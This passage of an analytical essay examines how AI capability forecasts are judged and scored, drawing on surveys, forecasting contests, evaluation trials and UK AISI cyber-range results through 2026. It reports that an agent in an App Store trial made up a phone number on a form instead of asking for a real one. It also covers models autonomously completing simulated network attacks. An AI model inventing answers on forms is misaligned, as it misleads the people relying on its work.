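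She had also left the cost limit loose. In a footnote to the January forecasts in Planned Obsolescence, she explains that an exact budget rarely matters, because a model usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it far more cheaply than a person. In doubtful cases, she imagined spending about as much on computing as a person would charge. The party may be an exception, because agents might manage it only with more scaffold work and computing than it is worth. If a professional planner would charge $400, her rule allows about $400 of computing, but she doesn't say whether a programmer's week of work on the scaffold counts toward that limit.

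The forecast about a mathematics paper was also ambiguous because it combined proving a publishable theorem with writing a publishable paper, which should have been separate milestones. Cotra had decided by early August that agents had already beaten this forecast, since they had found proofs or counterexamples for real open questions and formal proof checkers had verified the results. When she announced this on X, several people replied that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she called the forecast "beaten in spirit", while allowing that agents might still not meet the literal wording by December.

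Cotra concluded that she had set her two video thresholds, a four-minute video and a convincing ten-minute film, too close together. Most of the difficulty may lie in making four coherent minutes. If so, models should reach both thresholds at nearly the same time, which makes 80% for one and 20% for the other hard to justify.

The wording of one forecast also seems to have changed. In the copy of the January post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the milestone is a win rate like that of "a top player" at *Slay the Spire 2*, which had not come out yet. In the version Cotra quoted in August, the top player has been playing for 50 hours, which makes the win rate easier to match. She may have clarified the wording after the game's release. Agents are too far behind for the change to matter so far, but in a closer case it could determine whether the milestone counts as reached.

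Cotra had two models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, do much of the grading. The list Fable graded included a game it had finished itself. The models disagreed about the party, and Fable at first counted the four-minute video as done. Cotra then asked both models for the best specific examples, and they found only the simpler scenes. Asking for examples was a better check than a second opinion, because two models trained on much of the same text can easily make the same mistake.

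### A procedure

A judge can avoid many of these difficulties by working through the following steps for each milestone:

1. Find a dated copy of the original wording, and list the evidence for and against each part of it.
2. Decide separately whether a model *could* do the task and whether one *has* done it.
3. If nobody has documented a serious attempt, commission a test.
4. Give the evidence to judges who did not make the forecast.
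5. If the wording has two reasonable readings, publish the verdict and the score under both.

For the child's party, the second step would give "possibly" for ability and "not as far as anyone knows" for use. Only a test is likely to give a more definite answer about ability. Cotra had said in January that for tasks too expensive to test, she would rely on friends who understand current AI well. That is a reasonable fallback, but a test with an actual party would be more convincing evidence.

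### Checking an announcement

Much of the evidence that a milestone has been reached comes from companies' announcements, which often combine several claims. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its agents had found an unusual enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system behind the best-known method of editing genes. Someone who had forecast that an AI would make a new biological discovery on its own might have marked the milestone as reached that day.

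The agents seem to have done a lot of the work. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to the company, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

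Whether this is a discovery depends on how strictly one defines the word. Anthropic does not yet know what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Dario Amodei had written on X that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, which is a much larger claim than having found a repeating pattern next to a gene.

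The finding may not be *new* either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same viral sequences. He called it "essentially the same finding", not just work on a related family of proteins.

He had also used Claude extensively for that research, which raises doubts about whether Claude made the discovery on its own. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with the model. If any of that material reached the agents, they may have been following a human lead without Anthropic's biologists knowing.

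Mestre's account doesn't prove that this happened. Two groups searching similar data can find the same thing independently, and using Claude for a project doesn't show that other copies of Claude can later draw on that work. A judge would need dated files from Copenhagen, the agents' full logs, and Anthropic's records of what went into the model's training to settle the question. Without them, the fair verdict on "a new discovery on its own" is "unresolved". Even if Mestre is right, the agents seem to have reached a more modest milestone, which is to search a large database and find something that specialists think is worth studying. Engelhart and other scientists said the finding deserved further investigation.

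### Commissioning a test

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe how to test an agent on one long, messy task in the real world. They recommend stating in advance what a success would show, doing dry runs, and monitoring the agent as it works. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, but should record every time they step in. Afterwards, they should publish the cost and the agent's logs.

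In one trial, Claude Opus 4.6, running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four of those interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold. The agent caused only the fifth, by losing track of where it had stored some login details.

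The agent met the criterion that Kapoor and colleagues had set in advance, but the app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store picture has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so Apple's approval is a lower standard than it may seem. The logs also show that when Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for a real one. An agent planning a party might also make up an answer when a caterer's form asks about allergies, and a judge who checked only that the food arrived on time might never notice.

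The trial cost about $1,000, and nearly all of it was for checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, not counting eight hours of people's time and $50 to set up the accounts and software. A test of party planning could cost a similar amount, plus the price of the party. The tester would have to decide beforehand what the parents may do. For example, the tester could allow them to pay a deposit that requires an adult's signature, but reminding the agent to order a cake would count as help.

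An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three independent tests in a row, so three failures would not rule out the ability.

### Choosing the judges

Different judges can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors knew the questions well enough to judge the results. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper worthy of a top conference, with $3,000 of computing for the model itself and more for experiments.

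The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the scaffold. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in data and concluded that no such method could work, which the paper's author called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

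The agents could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. One, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early versions, and both agents cited this in their final reports. A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, never recommended acceptance. A company using the Stanford tool as its judge could have announced that an agent had written a paper good enough for a top conference.

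The conference's reviewers might not have settled the matter either. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. A company can also submit many papers and mention only those that were accepted. If each of 20 papers independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets in. Cotra's mathematics milestone has the same problem, because she asked for a paper that "could get published" without saying how often.

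Expert judges have their own biases. The judges in this study knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely soon, which they disclosed as a possible bias. The researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw mostly the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. This is good evidence that these agents failed at these two questions, but two questions are too few to settle what agents can do in AI research generally.

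Before the runs, the team also asked twelve of its collaborators what they expected. Their median forecast gave a 30% chance that the authors would at least weakly accept a paper. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical trouble wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Recording such expectations in advance makes it harder to claim later that the result was obvious.

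Cotra and the AI Futures Project both judged their own forecasts. Cotra doesn't seem to have favoured herself, since counting the mathematics paper as reached makes her 20% forecast look worse. But a forecaster who is fair about the score can still be too ready or too reluctant to see fast progress. Independent judges would help, especially if they didn't know which tasks had been given 80% and which 20%.

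### Scoring both readings

On a strict reading of Cotra's list, models had reached two of the easier tasks by 13 August, *Pokémon* and the olympiad. A lenient reading adds the visual novel and the mathematics paper. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is the same for both:

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks reached | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Harder tasks reached | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
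| Sum of squared errors | 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.04 = 2.20 | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 2.20 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Each forecast adds 0.04 to the sum if it was on the right side of 50% and 0.64 if it was on the wrong side. Under both readings, three forecasts were on the wrong side. A calibrated forecaster who gave these probabilities should expect two, for a score of 0.16. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

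The matching scores are partly a coincidence. The score falls to 0.16 if only the visual novel counts and rises to 0.28 if only the paper counts. The score also can't show whether Cotra expected too much or too little, because it would be 0.34 whether models had reached all ten tasks or none. Anyone reporting the score should therefore also report the number of tasks reached.

All of these scores are provisional because 140 days of the year remained. Models may still complete a task by December that they hadn't completed in August, and the tasks already completed will still count. If models produce the four-minute video, the strict score improves to 0.16. If they also produce the festival-quality film, it returns to 0.22. The two video forecasts together add 0.68 to the sum if models manage both tasks or neither, so setting the thresholds too close together guarantees a poor score for the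 pair in either case.

The August count should be compared with the number of tasks expected by August. If the chance of reaching each task had been constant from 14 January, an 80% chance by the end of December would become about 62% by 13 August, and a 20% chance would become about 13%. The olympiad should keep its full 80% because the exam was already over. These chances add up to about four tasks, the same as the lenient count and twice the strict one. The count alone therefore doesn't establish Cotra's estimate that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her estimate also reflects how far ahead mathematics seemed and how close some of the other tasks were. The number expected by August would be lower if the chance of reaching each task rises during the year as models improve, which is likely.

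Ten forecasts are also too few to say much about Cotra's skill. If they were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0.22 or worse 32% of the time, and about 12% of the time would do worse than someone who always said 50%. It would take about 64 independent forecasts like these for the gap between 0.16 and 0.22 to reach twice the standard error.

Cotra's ten forecasts are correlated, so they contain less information than ten independent ones would. A planner that can handle a wedding can almost certainly handle a child's party, and one new model could make the video, the film and the better game possible within the same month.

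## How past forecasts have fared, and whether they run too low

Much larger groups have recorded forecasts about AI since 2016, and the target dates for many of those forecasts have passed. In nearly all of the best-known misses, AI did something sooner or scored higher than people expected. Whether these misses show a lasting bias depends partly on how many less famous forecasts were right or too high, and partly on how many of the misses are independent evidence.

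### Surveys of researchers since 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted responded. The respondents estimated when 32 AI milestones would become feasible, and on average expected 20 of them within ten years.

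Ajeya Cotra looked back at these forecasts in 2023 and found them reasonably well calibrated overall, though game-playing and robotics had advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, and language, including programming, had advanced faster. For example, the researchers expected AI to write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, in about 2026, but it did so in 2021.

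The next two surveys came before and after a period of rapid progress in language models. In 2019 another team surveyed 296 researchers, who expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). AI Impacts then repeated its own survey with nearly the same questions from 12 June to 3 August 2022 (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*), closing it about four months before ChatGPT came out. In Cotra's judgement, ChatGPT and GPT-4 then did some tasks years earlier than forecast, including writing an essay for a high-school history class and beating an expert at open-ended factual questions whose answers anyone could look up.

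The essay forecast is less clearly a miss than it sounds. The milestone as Cotra quotes it doesn't mention a grade, and a model that already existed in mid-2022 might have written an essay good enough to pass. If so, the researchers were wrong about what models could already do, as well as about when they would improve.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave at least a 50% chance by 2028 to several milestones. These included AI building a payment-processing website from scratch and making a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new one. Agents had written a browser and a compiler by early 2026, which suggests that AI can already build the website or soon will. But a forecast of at least 50% by 2028 allows for an earlier date, so it would not be far off if AI reached the milestone in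 2026.

The newest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which came out in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, almost a year before Claude Opus 4.5, so the survey was already old when it appeared. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year in which each round of the survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) at 50%:

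| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

It is too early to call any of these dates wrong, but the revisions can suggest whether the forecasts were biased. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose an earlier date now, so unbiased forecasts should move later about as often as they move earlier. All three revisions here went earlier, by 19 years in total. This is weak evidence that each group reacted too little to what it had seen. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go earlier one time in eight. The respondents also changed between rounds, and 12 of the 19 years came from the single revision that followed ChatGPT.

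Changing the question shifts the forecast much more than eight years of progress did. When AI Impacts asked in its 2024 survey when all occupations would become automatable, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' researchers are not sure why the gap is so large. Because the same group gave two such different answers, it is hard to say that it expects too little.

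The mix of respondents could bias the dates in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which should make the dates too early. But only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited for the 2024 round replied, and according to Portfolio, the sample probably contains too few employees of the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Those employees may have known about results that the others hadn't seen, so having too few of them could make the dates too late.

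### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt's contest produced the most dramatic miss on record. In August 2021 his research group asked forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU. The other two tested computer vision. Steinhardt scored the first round in *ai forecasting one year in*:

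| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given full probability distributions, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far upper tails. This was partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have exceeded his 95th percentile.

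A separate forecast did not have this limit. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. A model's 2022 score was at roughly the 75th percentile of that forecast, so skilled forecasters with suitable software had given about a one-in-four chance that models would score higher than that by 2026.

Steinhardt suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but this is a guess because hardly any of them had written down their predictions. He was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected a score as high as 52% on MATH by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

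Steinhardt and the forecasters on Metaculus did better in the second round. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well within the ranges they had expected. Hypermind's MMLU forecast was again so low that the result lay far outside its distribution. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt recalls noticing in July 2022 that Hypermind's median for the following June was 72.5%, when combining two already published methods should have given about 74.2%. The Hypermind forecasters must have been missing something about the state of the field that summer. One participant in the contest suggested that the website made this worse by plotting the current score, which may have drawn less informed people towards that number.

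### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in the same year, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have known answers so far. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened in AI:

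| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every question, but their olympiad forecast was still very wrong. A forecast of 8.6% for something that happens adds 0.84 to a Brier score before averaging, and a forecast of 2.3% adds 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

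The four outcomes are far from independent, because better language models make all of them more likely, so the tournament is closer to one large surprise than to four. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would be overwhelming evidence of bias. If they were so closely linked that one set of advances would bring about all four, the chance would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The true figure is somewhere in between, and nobody knows where.

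These forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts were again the more optimistic group, which this time made them less accurate.

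The persuasion part of the tournament sometimes moved people in the wrong direction. A reader commenting on Cotra's essay noted that experts' forecasts for the cost of the largest training run started well above the superforecasters' and fell after the discussion, while the superforecasters' rose only a little. Both groups ended at $100–180 million, which Cotra thought was far too low. One argument for a low figure was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, a yearly review by investors, now treats a training run costing more than $1 billion as having already happened.

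Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat extending the trend.

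That result doesn't fully apply to AI. Predicting no change would have failed on all four of the AI outcomes, and a trend can mislead when a benchmark is new. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported in 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size. Extending that trend to June 2022 would have given a forecast even lower than Hypermind's 12.7%.

### The AI Digest survey

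People who already expected fast progress did much better a few years later. The AI Digest survey collected forecasts around the end of 2024 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts 421 participants (the AI Futures Project's figure is 413), most of whom had found the survey through X or a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Leaving aside the questions about risk ratings, their median forecasts compare with the results as follows:

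| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
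| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact. The FrontierMath forecast was this accurate partly because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was still open, so some respondents had already seen most of the increase they were asked to forecast.

Epoch AI read the reasons some participants gave for their forecasts on Cybench, the benchmark where forecasts were furthest off. Many had said that the tasks looked hard, without extending any trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because they thought a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny, but companies did publish them.

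The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but OpenAI's later audit found flaws in the test, so the participants may have misjudged the test more than the models. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions could hold scores down to about 80%, because the models in its own runs had together solved 87% of the problems. Even that combined figure is slightly below the 88% that the median participant expected from a single model.

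The revenue forecast was half the true figure, partly because it started from an outdated baseline. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median participant expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would give about $22 billion from the corrected baseline and remove two-fifths of the error. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

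Cotra, who came third in this survey, said her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue, which she expected to be about $17 billion. She pointed out that this is the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", an outcome the participants had given a 30% chance. Many of them had argued, apparently correctly, that models would not help experts develop a new threat of this kind. But a model could also be rated "high" for giving meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course.

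A single yes after a 30% forecast is unremarkable, since events that calibrated forecasters put at 30% should happen three times in ten. Epoch AI thinks this one fits a wider pattern of underestimation, and mentions research in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models help people with biological work. The rating is weaker evidence because OpenAI decides it.

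### The LEAP panel's first results

The LEAP panel's forecasts mostly concern 2030 and later, but a few already look too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

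The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% meant about two and 33% meant five. No earlier model had solved more than one, but together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The problems also change regularly and the best score on any set counts, so one lucky set is enough to settle the question for 2030. The institute is probably right that the experts' forecasts were too low, but five correct solutions are too few to tell by how much.

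When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had reported was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. At the faster four-month rate, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours. The experts therefore seem to have trusted the long trend over the recent one, as Cotra did in January.

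For later years they expected much less than either trend. At seven months per doubling, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would grow to eight hours by about September 2027. But the median expert gave eight hours only a 50% chance by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The experts were therefore more cautious than the superforecasters on this question, unlike in the 2022 tournament. Some experts may have expected progress to slow, or METR to run out of tasks that could measure it. Others may not have done the calculation, a kind of error people also make with exponential growth in other subjects.

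### Counting the misses

A simple test of bias is to count how many forecasts were too low and how many were too high. In these four projects, 12 forecasts about tests of AI clearly missed, ten of them too low and two too high. Four of the 12 came from Hypermind's first round, four from the persuasion tournament, three from AI Digest and one from LEAP. The count leaves out two AI Digest forecasts that were almost exact. If the misses were independent and equally likely to fall in either direction, ten or more of the 12 would be too low only about 2% of the time.

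These forecasts are not independent, because MATH and MMLU both appear twice and one strong model can raise several scores together. A sceptic could reasonably count each project once. All four projects' forecasts leaned low, which would happen by luck about 6% of the time if high and low were equally likely. This is some evidence that forecasts underestimate progress, at least on test scores, but it is far from proof.

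Whether forecasts were too high or too low is better evidence of bias than how far off they were. In August 2021 the best MATH score was 6.9%, and a best score can't fall. A forecast of 12.7% could therefore be too high by at most six points, but too low by more than 87. When possible errors are this lopsided, forecasters whose medians are too high as often as too low will still, on average, seem to have expected too little progress.

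Sudden jumps add to the difficulty. The MATH score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model. Cotra dates the Minerva paper to 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline, while Steinhardt remembers it coming out on the day of the deadline. The previous published result was about 7%. If Google had waited until July, the Hypermind forecasts would have been judged slightly too optimistic, unless someone had published the earlier 20% result that the Minerva paper mentions as unpublished.

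A later publication date would have made only that one forecast look better. The same forecasters expected a best score of 52% by June 2025, and the actual best score was well past that by June 2023. Sudden jumps in scores are a reason to distrust a forecast for any single date, but they don't explain why scores passed a four-year forecast within two years.

Researchers disagree about how far anyone could foresee such jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models got better at sharply once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. If a jump is unforeseeable, even a good forecaster will be surprised by its date, but should allow for it with a long upper tail. Unforeseeability therefore doesn't excuse the Hypermind forecasts for MATH, because their upper tail was also too short.

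Forecasts have been too high in other areas. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected too much progress in robotics and games, the Hypermind forecasters expected too much progress on deliberately altered pictures, and the AI Digest participants expected more public concern than there was. *AI 2027* predicted that the measures it tracked would rise about 1.5 times as fast as they did. Most of the State of AI Report's failed predictions were also too early. In 2018 its writers predicted that access to Asian chip firms would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A yearly review gets attention for bold predictions, so its writers have a reason to predict events before they are likely.

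The record suggests that forecasting too low is a feature of particular groups and subjects more than of AI forecasting in general. Superforecasters without a background in AI forecast much too low on language and mathematics in 2021 and 2022. The AI Digest participants, who followed the field closely, were roughly right on average about benchmarks by 2025. But participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, and if anything slightly less so.

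Outdated information also contributed to some of the lowest forecasts. The tournament's superforecasters at first put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, because they had missed the Minerva paper, which appeared around the time their first answers were due. Hypermind's second MMLU forecast and the AI Digest revenue question had similar problems. In a field that moves this quickly, information that is a few months old makes a forecast too low even if the forecaster has the rate of progress right.

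### Milestones compared with scores

Cotra originally worried that people's forecasts miss real-world milestones by more than they miss benchmark scores. Her loose comparison from mid-2022 is still the best evidence for this. The AI Digest survey points the same way, because its participants predicted most benchmarks more accurately than revenue or public concern. Their forecasts were too high on one of those two and too low on the other, which suggests that real-world effects are harder to predict, not that people always underestimate them. Revenue and public concern also aren't milestones in the sense of tasks that a model completes.

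Forecasts of scores and milestones can be compared by dividing the expected time by the actual time. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write quicksort in about ten years, and it took five. In 2021 forecasters expected the best MATH score to pass 50% after nearly four years, and it took ten months. The score forecast was further off, because the expected time was more than four times the actual time, compared with about twice for quicksort. People remember both examples because they were surprising, so they can't settle which kind of forecast is less accurate, but they show how easily the choice of examples could change the answer.

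Recent forecasts of actual tasks are few, and their record is mixed. *hurtling through 2026* reports that some of Cotra's milestones arrived early and others did not arrive at all. Before Kirgis and colleagues had agents write research papers, five of their twelve collaborators put the chance of an acceptable paper at 40% or more, including one at 95%, but the agents did not produce one. The group was better at predicting why the agents would fail. When asked what would go wrong if the agents fell short, seven of the twelve chose creativity and judgement, and only one chose execution.

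The AI Impacts surveys have by far the most milestone forecasts, but each respondent in 2022 saw only a random selection of the questions, so fewer people forecast each milestone than the total number of respondents. Measuring a forecast's error also requires someone to judge when AI reached the milestone, and for an essay or a song that judgment can change the error by a year or more. None of these projects had the same people forecast both a score and performance on a closely related task for the same date. A researcher could do that fairly cheaply, for example by asking a panel when a model will reach 90% on a programming benchmark and when a maintainer will merge nine out of ten of its fixes without asking for changes.

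## What underestimates cost, and how to guard against them

Being ten months wrong about a test score does little harm unless someone uses the forecast to decide when to start preparing. In that case, underestimating progress can leave them too little time, because most preparations can't be finished quickly once the ability has arrived.

### Forecast errors and lead times

Suppose a hospital group expects that in 24 months agents will be able to break into its network without human help. Rebuilding the network to withstand them takes 12 months, so the group has 12 months of slack. The forecast assumed that agents' time horizon doubles every seven months, which allows for 3.4 doublings in 24 months. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, the same growth takes just under 14 months, and the slack falls to less than two months.

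A group that trusted the forecast and started as late as possible, in month 12, would finish in month 24, after its network had been exposed for more than ten months. If the group instead expects four-month doublings when the true figure is seven, the 24 months become 42 and the new defences are ready 18 months early. If they cost £10 million, spending the money that early costs about £760,000 in interest at 5% a year, plus upkeep, but ten months of exposure could easily cost a hospital more.

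If the group can estimate both costs, it can work out when to finish. Let e be the cost of each month that the defences are ready too early, and u the cost of each month that they are late. The expected cost is lowest if the group finishes on the date by which the ability has this probability of having arrived:

e ÷ (e + u)

If a month of exposure is nine times as bad as a month of early readiness, the group should finish by the date when there is a 10% chance that it is already too late. The LEAP panel's percentile scores are based on the same reasoning. If the group thinks four-month and seven-month doublings are equally likely, it should plan for the faster one and start within two months. It can do this without raising its estimate of how likely the faster rate is.

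### Hacking ability in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Growth that takes 24 months at the first rate takes 14 at the second, so the estimate changed enough in three months to produce the hospital's error. Two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

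The test had also become too easy for the models. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a low budget that keeps models comparable, but Mythos Preview still completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Six long tasks, few of them timed on people, are weak evidence for the exact figures. The 4.7-month estimate is more reliable than this suggests, though, because it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

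AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In one, The Last Ones, an attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

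AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, which had been out since September, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the median successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

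AISI's prediction was wrong, but part of the error came from a fault in the cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range also had no security staff to notice an attack, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold or a larger budget might have made the attacks faster. The next version of the range will fix the router, which should show how much the fault helped the models.

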